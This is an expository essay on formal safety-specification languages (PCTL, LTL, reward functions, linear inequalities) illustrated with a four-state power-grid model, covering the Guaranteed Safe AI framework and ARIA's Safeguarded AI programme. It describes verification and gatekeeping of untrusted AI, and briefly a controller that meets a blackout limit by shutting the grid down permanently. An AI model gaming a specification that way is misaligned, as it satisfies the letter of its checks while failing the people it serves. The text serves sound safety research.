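# Formal languages for safety specifications over probabilistic world models

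## What a safety specification is, and the model used as an example

A safety specification is a formal statement of which behaviours or effects of an AI system are acceptable. "Formal" means that the statement is written in a language with exact rules of grammar and meaning, like a programming language, so it can be read in only one way. The sentence "the controller must not cause a blackout" is not formal because it doesn't specify the time period, the probability, or the alternative used for comparison. Settling these details requires a mathematical description of how the world responds to the system's actions (a world model) and a procedure for determining how far the system meets the specification in that model (a verifier).

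No language for such specifications has become standard. Probabilistic temporal logics can express limits on the probability that events happen in a certain order or by a certain time. Other proposals use claims about a whole set of probability distributions, for cases where nobody can justify picking one. Causal claims compare what a system causes with what would have happened otherwise. Methods from category theory, the mathematics of how structures fit together, derive claims about a large system from claims about its parts. These approaches differ in what they can express and in how hard the resulting specifications are to check. A very small example is enough to show many of these differences.

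### A power grid with four states

The example models an electricity grid in hourly steps. In each hour, the grid is running normally, running under strain, shut down safely, or blacked out. For each of these states, the table gives the probability of each state in the next hour.

| From | to normal | to strained | to shutdown | to blackout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Strained | 0.90 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
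| Shutdown | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blackout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Once the grid enters shutdown or blackout, it stays there. Real grids recover, but this simplification keeps the arithmetic short. A table like this describes a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. Fixing the probabilities is a strong assumption, because it means that only the present state affects what happens next. For example, a strained grid recovers with probability 0.90 whether this is its first strained hour of the day or its fifth.

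A grid that starts out normal takes at least two hours to black out, and the probability that it does so in exactly two hours is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Updating the probabilities hour by hour gives the results for longer periods. After 24 hours, the grid has blacked out with probability about 0.019, has shut down with probability 0.172, and is still running with probability 0.808.

Let x be the probability that a strained grid ever blacks out. A normal grid eventually becomes strained with probability 1, so its probability of ever blacking out is also x. A strained grid blacks out in the next step with probability 0.01 and returns to normal with probability 0.90, so x = 0.01 + 0.90x, which gives x = 0.1. The grid has a blackout risk of roughly 2% over a day and 10% over its lifetime. Both figures are reachability probabilities, which measure how likely a run is to enter a given set of states,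 either at any time or within a stated number of steps.

The four-state table does not give the controller a choice of actions. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the controller picks an action in each state, and the action determines the probabilities for the next move. When the grid is strained, for example, the controller might choose between disconnecting some customers and starting reserve plants, and each action would have its own row of probabilities. A policy is the rule for picking actions. It may use everything observed so far, and it may pick at random. Fixing a policy that depends only on the present state turns the MDP into a Markov chain. If the policy also depends on the past, the states must be expanded to record the history it uses. The four-state table is best read as a Markov chain produced this way, describing the grid and its controller together.

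### The definition of 2024

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper, combines a world model, a specification and a verifier in a single framework. It proposes giving AI systems a quantitative guarantee, relative to an explicit model of the world, instead of a record of tests passed. In the paper, "safety" means the most important requirements of correct behaviour. In formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, the word covers only requirements whose violation shows up after finitely many steps.

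Their Appendix B gives the definition in symbols. Let S be the set of world states, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. For any set X, let Δ(X) be the set of probability distributions over X, P(X) the set of subsets of X, and X* the set of finite sequences of members of X.

- A policy is a function π: (O × A)* × O → Δ(A). It takes the past observations and actions, with the latest observation, and returns a distribution over actions.
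- A world model is a function m: S × A → P(Δ(O × S)). It takes a state and an action, and returns a set of distributions over the next observation and the next state.
- A safety specification is a function ψ: Π × M → [0,1], where Π is the set of all policies and M the set of all world models. It gives each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1.
- A verifier for ψ is an algorithm V: Π × M → P([0,1]) that computes or estimates ψ(π, m) and returns a set of values.

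A guaranteed safe AI system consists of a policy, a model, a specification and a verifier, and the verifier's answer must lie in some permissible set.

For the grid, the model returns a set with one member, the matching row of the table. If the engineers knew only a range for the blackout probability, the model would return every distribution compatible with that range (usually a credal set). A specification could be the function that equals 1 when the probability of a blackout within 24 hours is at most 0.02, and 0 otherwise. The grid scores 1 on this specification, but it would score 0 if the 24-hour limit were removed.

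Appendix B leaves the user to choose the starting state, which can change the verdict. A grid that starts strained blacks out within 24 hours with probability 0.027, so it fails the limit that a grid starting normal meets. From here on, the grid starts normal unless the text names another state. The user must also choose how a specification reduces a set of distributions to one number, and using the worst member of the set is the natural choice for a guarantee.

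The larger omission is a language for writing specifications. Any function from policies and models to [0,1] counts as a specification under Appendix B. There are uncountably many such functions, but a language has only countably many formulas because each formula is a finite string of symbols. Every language therefore fails to express most specifications, and the choice of language determines which ones people can write down. Dalrymple and colleagues mention two options in passing. One is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), whose formulas put thresholds on the probability of temporal events. The other is a list of linear inequalities between reachability probabilities, all of which must hold. They also rank ways of producing specifications on a scale from 0 to 7, but this scale is not a specification language.

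Much work on AI safety expresses what a system should do as a reward function, which scores states or steps. The system then tries to maximise its total score. The framework accepts bounded reward functions as specifications but excludes unbounded evaluations of the state of the world, because it should be possible to satisfy a specification completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure" (footnote 10). For example, a controller can completely satisfy a requirement to keep the daily blackout risk under 2%. If its goal is instead to deliver as many megawatt-hours as possible, it always has a reason to take another risk or bring another power station under its control.

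The argument is sound, but limiting scores to the range [0,1] does not by itself remove the pressure to keep raising them. Suppose a policy that delivers energy E is scored by E/(1 + E). This score always lies between 0 and 1, so Appendix B allows it, but it never reaches 1 and rises with every extra unit of energy. The footnote presents a bound only as the minimum that complete satisfaction requires. Removing the pressure takes a threshold, either in the specification or in the permissible set (for instance, accepting any score of 0.9 or more), and a system that stops trying to raise the score once it has passed the threshold.

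The verifier's definition appears to contain a misprint. Footnote 16 allows a verifier that never stops and produces "a sequence of increasingly accurate estimates", with a time parameter t. The printed condition is V(π, m, t) ⊆ V(π, m, t′) whenever t ≤ t′. Under this condition, every later set contains the earlier ones, so the estimates could never become more precise.

Suppose the verifier estimates the probability that the grid ever blacks out by following the chain for k hours. The true value is at least the probability of a blackout by hour k, and at most 1 minus the probability of a shutdown by hour k, because a grid that has shut down can no longer black out.

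| Hours followed | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 24 | 0.019 | 0.828 |
| 240 | 0.089 | 0.200 |
| 1,000 | 0.09999 | 0.10009 |

Each interval lies inside the one before, and they close in on 0.1. Under the printed condition, the verifier could never narrow its first answer, "somewhere between 0 and 1". The inclusion should read V(π, m, t′) ⊆ V(π, m, t). The printed version would make sense if V returned the values ruled out so far, but in Appendix B it estimates the value of ψ. Even the corrected condition doesn't make the verifier trustworthy, because the intervals can shrink towards a wrong number. A guarantee also requires every set to contain the true value, but Appendix B doesn't include that requirement and also allows mere estimates.

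All of this holds only relative to the model, which may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple correction. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a proof that covers n steps deserves confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ in the real world. For the grid over 24 hourly steps, an ε of 0.001 gives 0.976. That leaves a chance of up to 2.4% that the model is wrong at some step, which is more than the 1.9% blackout risk calculated within the model. A specification language cannot correct a bad model, but it can let people state their doubts about the model, which is a large part of the case for sets of distributions.

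### Where the demand for a language comes from

Much of the current interest in using one language for models, specifications and proofs comes from a single research programme. David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, proposed a plan for aligning powerful AI in a forum post that LessWrong's *Open Agency Architecture* page dates to 20 December 2022. Kolly and Segerie explained the plan in April 2023 in a text that Dalrymple proofread. People and AI systems would together write a model of the world and a list of outcomes to avoid, both in a formal language. They would train a policy inside the model, then model-check it, which means using a program to prove that the policy avoids those outcomes throughout the model. Kolly and Segerie thought the model would probably need a new programming language, perhaps one built on category theory. They wanted to use many models at once because nobody can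 put a defensible probability on some events, such as an unprecedented market crash. As far as they knew, nobody had ever run a simulation on that basis.

Dalrymple took these ideas to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, and set out a programme thesis there in February 2024 in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024). Two months later, in a call for proposals on theory also titled *Safeguarded AI* (ARIA, 2024), the agency requested syntax and exact semantics for one or more languages in which people, and later AI systems, could define world models, probabilistic specifications, neural-network controllers and proof certificates. A certificate is a mathematical object that proves a claim and is easier to check than to find. Correctness would mean that the probability of harm stays below a limit in every model in a class, because using a single probabilistic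 model would assume too much knowledge.

The call was fairly modest about specifications. It said the language "could" support linear inequalities between the probabilities of conditions at different times, combined with "and" and "or". For example, a specification for the grid could be that at hour 24 the probability of being blacked out is at most 0.02 and at most an eighth of the probability of being shut down. This specification holds, and the blackout probability is a ninth of the shutdown probability. The call also said the language "may" support a richer probabilistic temporal logic.

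ARIA then stopped the part of the programme that was to build specialised machine-learning systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview of 28 November, Dalrymple said this was because he now expected general-purpose models to acquire most of the needed abilities anyway. Nora Ammann later succeeded him as programme director, and he became a technical adviser.

In May 2026, Ammann restated the aims in *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0 of the thesis. The original programme was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act in the world only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely and emphasises making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The £18 million originally intended for machine learning went to the tools.

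The work on languages continued through all this, and its wording on specifications became firmer. Temporal logic had been optional in 2024, but Ammann now describes specifications as claims in probabilistic temporal logic and as counterfactual queries. Her example is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. That comparison requires something beyond ordinary temporal logic, because it involves two courses of events and a temporal formula ordinarily describes one. She also wants models that can have infinitely many states, or even infinite-dimensional ones, so a grid with four states can show what can be expressed in a language but very little about whether the language scales.

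The programme has not yet produced its main result, which ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on theory describes as one dissertation-length definition of the languages. The page lists 22 projects, 15 active and 7 closed. The active projects include certificates for temporal logic, a probabilistic logic written in diagrams, and a categorical theory of specification languages.

The newest funding is for cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* overview reports £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure, and ARIA now accepts further cybersecurity proposals on a rolling basis. Security proofs about code usually cover every possible input and often involve no probabilities, so these projects may make less use of a language's probabilistic features than a power grid would have. Ammann still lists energy systems, clinical trials and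 epidemics as possible applications, and probabilities are hard to avoid in those areas.

### Two yardsticks

One way to compare the candidate languages is by what they can express. A language that can express "the grid blacks out within 24 hours with probability at most 0.02" may be unable to express "the controller makes a blackout no more likely than inaction would", or "the limit holds for every recovery rate between 0.85 and 0.95". The test is whether some formula in the language distinguishes two situations that should get different verdicts.

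The other measure of a language is what people can check, and claims in a more expressive language are usually harder to check. ARIA wrote in *Clarification questions*, its answers to applicants, that it was willing to give up decidability to gain expressiveness. A class of claims is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the correct yes-or-no answer. Claims about reachability in the grid are decidable because they reduce to a few linear equations or a finite number of hourly steps. For richer models and languages, there may be no such algorithm.

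A certificate can prove a particular claim even when no algorithm can decide every claim. Suppose someone claims that the grid's lifetime blackout risk is at most 0.1, and offers as proof one number per state: 0.1 for normal, 0.1 for strained, 0 for shutdown and 1 for blackout. The checker confirms that, from each state, the average number an hour later is no higher than the current one. For normal the average is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1, and for strained it is 0.90 × 0.1 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.1. Shutdown and blackout are final, so their numbers stay the same. Since the number does not rise on average, and a blackout counts as 1, the probability of ever reaching a blackout cannot exceed the starting value of 0.1.

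The check does not depend on where the numbers came from. ARIA's plan relies on this by having an untrusted AI system search for the proof and a small, rigorous program check it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that such a program can be a few hundred lines long. ARIA acknowledges that the search may fail even when the claim is true and provable, so a missing certificate is not evidence of danger.

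No algorithm or certificate can establish whether a formula means what its author intended. Suppose the grid's controller could also order a shutdown at will, and the specification contained only the limit on blackouts. A controller that shut the grid down in its first hour would leave everybody without electricity for good, yet it would satisfy the specification with a blackout probability of 0 and a valid certificate. A person has to read the formula and notice that it leaves out the supply of power. Ammann expects this part of the work to matter more as proofs become easier to produce, because trust will then depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. A language that lets experts express everything would still do poorly here if nobody else could see what a specification leaves out, however good the language's algorithms.

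## What probabilistic temporal logics can say

Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) in 1994. They started from computation tree logic, an older language for claims about every possible run of a system or at least one run, and replaced "every" and "at least one" with a probability threshold.

The change matters even when the threshold is 1. A normal grid could stay normal forever, so not every run becomes strained. But the probability of staying normal for k hours is 0.9ᵏ, which shrinks towards 0 as k grows, so the grid becomes strained with probability 1.

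### Grammar and meaning

Engineers first attach labels to the states of the model, such as "strained" or "blackout". PCTL has state formulas, which are true or false in a state, and path formulas, which are true or false of an infinite run. *Probabilistic Model Checking*, by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, gives the following grammar, where a is a label, p a probability, k a whole number, and ~ one of <, ≤, ≥ and >.

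- State formulas: Φ ::= true | a | ¬Φ | Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂ | P~p [φ]
- Path formulas: φ ::= X Φ | Φ₁ U Φ₂ | Φ₁ U≤k Φ₂

The symbols ¬ and ∧ mean "not" and "and". For a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the other operators have these meanings:

- X Φ ("next") holds if s₁ satisfies Φ.
- Φ₁ U≤k Φ₂ ("bounded until") holds if some state sᵢ with i ≤ k satisfies Φ₂ and every state before it satisfies Φ₁.
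- Φ₁ U Φ₂ ("until") holds if Φ₁ U≤k Φ₂ holds for some k.
- P~p [φ] holds in a state s if the total probability of the runs from s that satisfy φ is ~ p.

The abbreviation F≤k Φ stands for true U≤k Φ and means that Φ becomes true within k steps. G≤k Φ means that Φ stays true for the next k steps. The grammar has no negation for path formulas, so P≥p [G≤k Φ] is defined as short for P≤1−p [F≤k ¬Φ]. Leaving out the bound ≤k removes the time limit.

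The operator P turns a path formula into a state formula, so one P can be nested inside another. An example in *Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic* (Katoen, 2011) places a threshold of 0.92 on the probability that the system avoids illegal states until, within 137 steps, it reaches a state from which it will, with probability 1, remain at its goal for the next 31 steps.

### Two formulas on the grid

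In PCTL, a 3% limit on the risk of a blackout within 24 hours is written P≤0.03 [F≤24 blackout]. The grid satisfies this formula because its daily risk is about 0.0192. It doesn't satisfy P≤0.03 [F blackout], which has no time limit, because its lifetime risk is 0.1.

A more cautious operator might also want the grid to stay away from risky states: with probability at least 0.99, the next 24 hours should never include a state whose blackout risk for the following hour exceeds 0.005. In PCTL this is

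P≥0.99 [G≤24 ¬P>0.005 [X blackout]].

Evaluation starts with the inner operator. The next-hour blackout risk is 0 in the normal and shutdown states, 0.01 in the strained state and 1 once the grid has blacked out. The grid must therefore avoid the strained and blackout states, and it can only reach blackout through the strained state. It stays normal for all 24 hours with probability 0.9²⁴, or about 0.08, so it enters the strained state with probability about 0.92. The formula fails by a wide margin even though the grid meets the 3% limit.

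On this grid, an engineer could get the same verdict without nesting by writing "strained or blackout" in place of the inner formula. But the two formulas can give different verdicts if the transition probabilities change. Suppose better protection equipment cuts the blackout risk of a strained hour from 0.01 to 0.004 and raises the shutdown risk to 0.096. Then only the blackout state is too risky, and the grid avoids it for 24 hours with probability 0.992, so the nested formula now holds. The formula that names the strained state still fails. With nesting, the specification defines what makes a state too risky, and the verifier uses the transition probabilities to work out which states meet that definition.

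### When the controller has a choice

*Debugging of Markov Decision Processes (MDPs) Models* (2016) uses the standard definition for MDPs, under which P~p [φ] holds only if the probability of φ meets the bound ~p under every policy.

Suppose the controller of a strained grid can start reserve plants or disconnect some customers. Starting the plants gives the probabilities in the original table. Disconnecting customers returns the grid to normal with probability 0.80, shuts it down with probability 0.198 and blacks it out with probability 0.002. A controller that always disconnects customers has a lifetime blackout risk of 0.002/0.2 = 0.01, against 0.1 for one that always starts the plants. The formula P≤0.03 [F blackout] fails on the MDP because always starting the plants exceeds the limit, even though always disconnecting customers meets it.

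This reading suits an untrusted controller, because a formula that holds on the MDP holds under every policy. To judge a particular policy, engineers evaluate a formula on the Markov chain that the policy produces. The formula ¬P>0.03 [F blackout] holds if at least one policy keeps the risk of a blackout at or below 0.03.

On a Markov chain, ¬P>0.03 and P≤0.03 mean the same thing, but on an MDP they don't, which makes nested formulas easy to get wrong. The inner operator quantifies over all policies afresh, including ones the controller isn't following. For example, the cautious operator's formula contains ¬P>0.005 [X blackout]. The strained state satisfies this on the MDP because disconnecting customers carries a blackout risk of only 0.002, even if the controller always starts the reserve plants instead. The strained state fails P≤0.005 [X blackout] because one available action carries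 a risk above 0.005.

### Neighbouring languages

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs. Its formulas can freely combine "next" and "until" with "and", "or" and "not", but it has no probability operator. Adding a probability threshold around an LTL formula gives a claim about a Markov chain, such as that at least 90% of runs satisfy the formula. PCTL* allows both free combination and nested thresholds, so it contains PCTL as well as LTL with a threshold.

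LTL with a threshold cannot express that a state is risky. Suppose the label "strained" covers two states. Under mild strain, the grid recovers with probability 0.90 and shuts down with probability 0.10. Under severe strain, it recovers with probability 0.90, shuts down with probability 0.08 and blacks out with probability 0.02. A normal grid enters each of these states with probability 0.05. Sequences of labels have the same probabilities as on the original grid, since a strained hour still ends in a blackout 1% of the time on average. Every LTL formula therefore has the same probability on both grids. However, the grids differ on the requirement that, with probability at least 0.95, the next 24 hours avoid any state whose next-hour blackout risk exceeds 0.015. The original grid avoids such states with probability 0.981, so it meets the requirement. The grid with two kinds of strain fails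 because it enters severe strain within 24 hours with probability 0.66.

PCTL can bound the probabilities of two events separately, but it can't always bound the probability that both happen in the same run. According to *On Probabilistic ω-Pushdown Systems, and ω-Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic* (2022), it is well known that P≥r [F a ∧ G b] has no equivalent in PCTL for r strictly between 0 and 1. On the grid, a could be "strained" and b "not blacked out". The formula would then mean that, with probability at least r, the grid is strained at some point and never blacks out. It can be written in LTL with a threshold and in PCTL*.

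Kwiatkowska and colleagues illustrate the limits of PCTL with a different formula, P~p [G F Φ], which bounds the probability that Φ recurs forever. The formula is a poor example for finite Markov chains, because PCTL can express the same property there. With probability 1, a run eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves, and it visits every state in that group again and again. The probability that Φ recurs forever is therefore the probability of reaching a group that contains a Φ-state, which PCTL can bound with P~p [F P≥1 [G P≥1 [F Φ]]].

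The linear inequalities that Dalrymple and colleagues mention can express the claim about strain without a blackout, even though they lack PCTL's nesting. Removing the runs that black out from the runs that become strained or black out leaves exactly the runs that become strained and never black out. The specification therefore requires the probability of reaching "strained or blackout" minus the probability of reaching "blackout" to be at least r. Over 24 hours on the grid, the difference is 0.920 − 0.019 = 0.901.

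Linear inequalities can also compare two risks, as in the earlier requirement that a blackout is at most an eighth as likely as a shutdown. None of the three temporal logics can express this. For example, suppose a grid goes in a single step to blackout with probability x, to shutdown with probability y, or to a safe final state. A temporal formula can only compare the probabilities of groups of these outcomes with fixed numbers. On a plot with x and y as axes, each comparison divides the possible grids along a line where x, y or x + y is constant. The line x = y/8 has a different slope, so no finite number of these comparisons can reproduce it. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) shows that PCTL also cannot express a bound on the probability of reaching A given that the run reaches B.

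The inequalities capture little about repetition, because a reachability probability depends only on the first time a run enters a set of states. For example, one grid switches between normal and strained every hour forever, while another becomes strained after an hour and stays that way. If both start normal, they have the same reachability probabilities for every set of labels and every time limit, even though only the first grid recovers.

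| Property | PCTL | LTL with a threshold | PCTL* | Linear inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With probability at least 0.95, no state in the next 24 hours has a next-hour blackout risk above 0.015 | yes | no | yes | no |
| With probability at least r, the grid becomes strained and never blacks out | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A blackout is at most an eighth as likely as a shutdown | no | no | no | yes |
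| With probability 1, every period of strain ends in a return to normal | yes | yes | yes | no |

Engineers can avoid some of these limits by adding memory to the model. If the grid model has separate states for "normal" and "normal again after strain", recovery can be expressed as a reachability property. Part of the specification is then in the model, so someone who reads only the formula won't see it.

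PCTL also cannot express some requirements that renew themselves every hour, such as "the grid is running, and with probability at least 0.5 it will be in a state next hour where this whole sentence is true again". *A Simple Probabilistic Extension of Modal Mu-calculus* (2015) proves that no PCTL formula is equivalent to a requirement of this form. The normal and strained states both satisfy this requirement, since even a strained grid is still running an hour later with probability 0.90. The nearest PCTL formula, P≥0.5 [G running], fails in both states because the grid eventually stops running with probability 1. Raising the requirement's hourly threshold to 0.95 rules out the strained state. This rules out the normal state too, because a normal grid has only a 0.9 chance of avoiding strain in the next hour.

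Greater expressive power also makes it harder to detect when a specification contradicts itself. *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable* (2024) proves that no algorithm can determine, for every PCTL formula, whether some Markov chain satisfies it.

### What reward functions leave out

Reward functions in reinforcement learning are usually scalar and Markovian, which means the reward R(s, a) is a single number that depends only on the current state and action. The score of a policy π is its expected total reward, J(π) = E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ)], where a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

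Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, asked which tasks a Markovian reward can express. They require the reward to rank all policies in the right order. A requirement that the right policy merely rank first would be much easier to meet, because for any policy that picks one fixed action in each state, some Markovian reward ranks it first. But training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters.

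Scalar Markovian rewards provably cannot combine several objectives except as a weighted sum. This rules out a natural task for a grid controller, keeping the blackout risk below a limit and, within that limit, delivering as much electricity as possible. Under a weighted sum, enough extra electricity can always make up for a little more blackout risk. Such a reward can express the task only in degenerate cases, such as when every policy already meets the limit.

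A richer kind of reward still can't express a probability limit. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating objectives. One of them can give any score to any complete run and then averages the scores, but it cannot express "reach a certain probability, and don't care about going higher". Suppose three controllers behave alike except that their blackout risks are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. Their average score is then a linear function of the risk. A limit of 0.03 should score the first two controllers equally, but a linear function that is equal at 0.01 and 0.02 has the same value at 0.04, so the third controller gets the same score despite exceeding the limit. PCTL's probability operator avoids this because it applies the threshold after averaging over runs.

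Discounting causes a separate problem for claims without a time limit. A controller that takes a dangerous shortcut with probability ε every hour will eventually cause a blackout with probability 1 for any positive ε, but never if ε is 0. A discounted penalty shrinks continuously to 0 as ε does, so it cannot reproduce this jump in probability. Subramani and colleagues use this kind of discontinuity to prove that LTL can express some rankings that Markovian rewards cannot.

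Rewards can also express some preferences that LTL cannot. A reward can easily put three deterministic controllers in strict order in a deterministic environment, but LTL cannot, because it scores each run 0 or 1. PCTL isn't among the 17 formalisms, but a single PCTL formula has the same weakness, since it only divides policies into those that pass and those that fail. Subramani and colleagues found no formalism that was both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise, though their results cover only policies that ignore the past.

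The closest match to nested PCTL is what Skalse and Abate call a modal task, which depends on what could happen as well as what does. Their examples include always being able to return to the starting state, and never entering a state from which it is possible to reach an unsafe state quickly. They suggest that the second instruction may be more robust than avoiding unsafe states, because a simulation can underestimate risks. They prove that for any one environment, some ordinary reward gives the same ranking as the modal task, but that no single reward does so in all environments unless the task isn't really modal. For example, a penalty for being strained discourages the controller from entering risky states on the original grid, but after the upgrade cuts the risk to 0.004, the same penalty discourages it from entering harmless ones.

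Skalse and Abate consider a separate reward for each environment inadequate, partly because reinforcement learning should work in unknown environments. This objection is weaker in the guaranteed safe AI framework, where the verifier has an explicit model and a program could compute the risky states and generate the penalties. But the generated reward would still go out of date whenever the model changes, and a person reading a list of penalties would have to guess the rule behind them. The results on limits apply fully to guaranteed safe AI because they don't depend on whether anyone knows the environment.

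### Severity, expected loss and tail risk

PCTL can distinguish a blackout in one street from a blackout across a country only if they have different labels. With a label for each size, a specification can set a separate limit for each, such as 0.02 a day for local blackouts and 0.0001 for national ones. A list of such limits approximates what Dalrymple and colleagues call a societal risk curve, which gives the acceptable yearly frequency of harmful events of each magnitude. Plain PCTL can therefore express severity if a few grades are enough and the model has states that can be labelled with them.

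To express expected loss, Kwiatkowska and colleagues extend the logic by attaching costs or rewards to states and transitions and adding an operator R with three forms. R~r [I=k] bounds the expected cost at step k, R~r [C≤k] bounds the expected total cost over k steps, and R~r [F Φ] bounds the expected total cost before the system reaches a Φ-state. If a shutdown costs 10 units and a blackout costs 100, the expected total cost over the grid's first 24 hours is 0.172 × 10 + 0.0192 × 100, or about 3.6, so R≤4 [C≤24] holds.

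The form with F gives an infinite expected total whenever the system has some chance of never reaching its target, because the definition assigns an infinite total to runs that never reach it. If each hour adds 1 to the total, the expected total before the grid stops running is 110 hours. The expected total before a blackout is infinite, because 90% of the grid's runs end in shutdown instead. A limit on the expected total before a blackout would therefore fail however safe the grid was.

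An expected cost of 3.6 could also come from a grid that loses 3.6 units every day, and many operators would prefer that to an occasional loss of 100. Skalse and Abate prove that adjusting a Markovian reward cannot produce this kind of caution. If two rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then the total of one is a rescaled and shifted version of the total of the other. So no reward's total can equal the logarithm of another reward's total, or apply to it any of the other standard curves that economists use for risk aversion. They note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where each state reveals the whole history.

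Quantiles deal with the problem more directly. The 95% quantile of the daily loss is the smallest value x such that the loss is at most x with probability at least 0.95. For the grid this is 10, because the loss exceeds 10 only in a blackout, and the grid avoids blackouts for a day with probability 0.981. The 99% quantile is 100. Requiring the 95% quantile to be at most 10 is the same as requiring the total loss to be at most 10 with probability at least 0.95. PCTL can express this requirement here because only a blackout raises the loss above 10. If every strained hour also added to the loss, the formula would need a bound on accumulated loss, or the model would need states that record the loss so far.

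Quantiles do not measure how bad the worst cases are. If a blackout caused a loss of 1,000 units instead of 100, the 95% quantile would still be 10, but the average loss over the worst 5% of days, known as the conditional value at risk, would rise from about 44 to about 389. Neither P nor R measures this average directly, but an expected loss can bound it from above. For any level ℓ, the average is at most ℓ plus the expected amount by which the loss exceeds ℓ, divided by 0.05. The best choice of ℓ makes the two equal. With blackouts at 100 units and ℓ = 10, the expected excess is 0.0192 × 90, or about 1.7, which gives 44 again. A limit on the average over the worst days can thus be written as an R formula once someone supplies a suitable ℓ. As with quantiles, a loss that builds up over many hours requires a model that keeps a running total. Recording totals from 0 to 1,000 in steps of 10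 takes up to 101 copies of every state.

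## What can be checked for temporal-logic claims

A program can always determine whether a model with finitely many states and known probabilities satisfies a given formula in PCTL, PCTL*, or LTL with a probability threshold. Checking is harder in practice because realistic models have many states, which slow it down, and because they can include states that the controller cannot observe and quantities, such as voltage, that vary continuously.

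### Model checking step by step

*Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* (Katoen, 2018) describes the standard algorithm for Markov chains, which works from the inside of a formula outwards. The algorithm finds the set of states that satisfy each subformula, then uses that set as a label when it evaluates the next larger subformula. For the cautious operator's formula, P≥0.99 [G≤24 ¬P>0.005 [X blackout]], it first multiplies the table of transition probabilities by the column (0, 0, 0, 1), which marks the blackout state. The result lists each state's blackout risk for the next hour, and the algorithm labels the normal and shutdown states as meeting the inner limit. With one more multiplication per hour, it then finds the probability of being outside those two states at some point within 24 hours. Only the shutdown state satisfies the whole formula.

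An operator without a time limit, such as F blackout, would need infinitely many multiplications, so the program solves linear equations instead. It first checks which transitions are possible, ignoring their exact probabilities, and finds that a blackout is impossible after a shutdown. If n and s are the probabilities of an eventual blackout from the normal and strained states, the remaining equations are n = 0.9n + 0.1s and s = 0.90n + 0.01, which give the familiar lifetime risk of 0.1 for both. Without the first check, the program could give a wrong answer, because the shutdown state leads only to itself and its equation would be x = x, which every number satisfies. Choosing x = 1 would give a blackout probability of 1 from every state.

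The running time is linear in the number of operators in the formula and in its largest time bound, and polynomial in the size of the chain. A time bound of one year in hourly steps requires 8,760 multiplications. About 13 successive squarings of the table would also suffice, but Katoen points out that this is inefficient because the powers of the table contain far fewer zeros than the table itself.

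On an MDP, the program needs the highest or lowest probability that any policy can achieve. Suppose again that the controller of a strained grid can either start reserve plants or disconnect customers. The highest lifetime blackout risk is the solution of a linear programme, which minimises n + s subject to three constraints:

- n ≥ 0.9n + 0.1s
- s ≥ 0.90n + 0.01 (starting the plants)
- s ≥ 0.80n + 0.002 (disconnecting customers)

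The minimum is at n = s = 0.1, so the formula P≤0.03 [F blackout] fails. Linear programmes take polynomial time to solve, so PCTL model checking for MDPs remains polynomial in the size of the model.

For large models, tools often use value iteration instead. It starts with a risk of 0 everywhere except in the blackout state, and repeatedly replaces each state's risk with the highest average risk of the next state that any action gives. The values rise towards the true ones, but the tool needs a rule for when to stop. If the rule is to stop once no value changes by 0.001 or more, the grid calculation ends after three rounds, with the normal state's risk at 0.0019. The true value is over fifty times higher, so the grid would wrongly pass the 3% limit. Interval iteration avoids this error by also computing a sequence of upper bounds and stopping only when the two sequences are close.

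Checking an LTL formula takes an extra step, in which a program translates the formula into an automaton, a finite machine that reads the labels of a run and tracks how much of the formula the run has satisfied. For "the grid becomes strained and never blacks out", the automaton only has to record whether a strained hour or a blackout has occurred. Combining the automaton with the model turns the formula into a reachability question. For the grid, the answer is 0.9, the probability of shutting down after at least one strained hour.

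The automaton can be very large. Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis showed in 1995 that checking LTL on an MDP takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula in the worst case. For a Markov chain, singly exponential time is enough. Both times are polynomial in the size of the model. Since most specifications are short, the size of the model is usually the bigger obstacle.

### Why the number of states grows so fast

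A model of one substation with four states is small, but a model of several such substations needs a state for every combination of their states, so each added substation multiplies the total by four.

| Substations | Combined states |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 |
| 20 | about 1.1 trillion |
| 30 | about 1.2 quintillion |

With 20 substations, storing a single 8-byte probability for each state takes 8.8 terabytes. An algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states is therefore exponential in the number of components. Symmetry can greatly reduce the number of states. If the 20 substations are interchangeable, the model only needs to record how many are in each state, which leaves 1,771 possibilities. Real substations have different neighbours and loads, so this reduction rarely applies in full. Another approach is to check components separately and combine the results, which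 category-theoretic methods try to make systematic.

Chip designers have faced the same growth for decades, even without probabilities in their models. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) reports that even small circuit modules can take days to verify, and that some checks never finish. Engineers often check only a limited number of steps instead.

### Hidden states and continuous states

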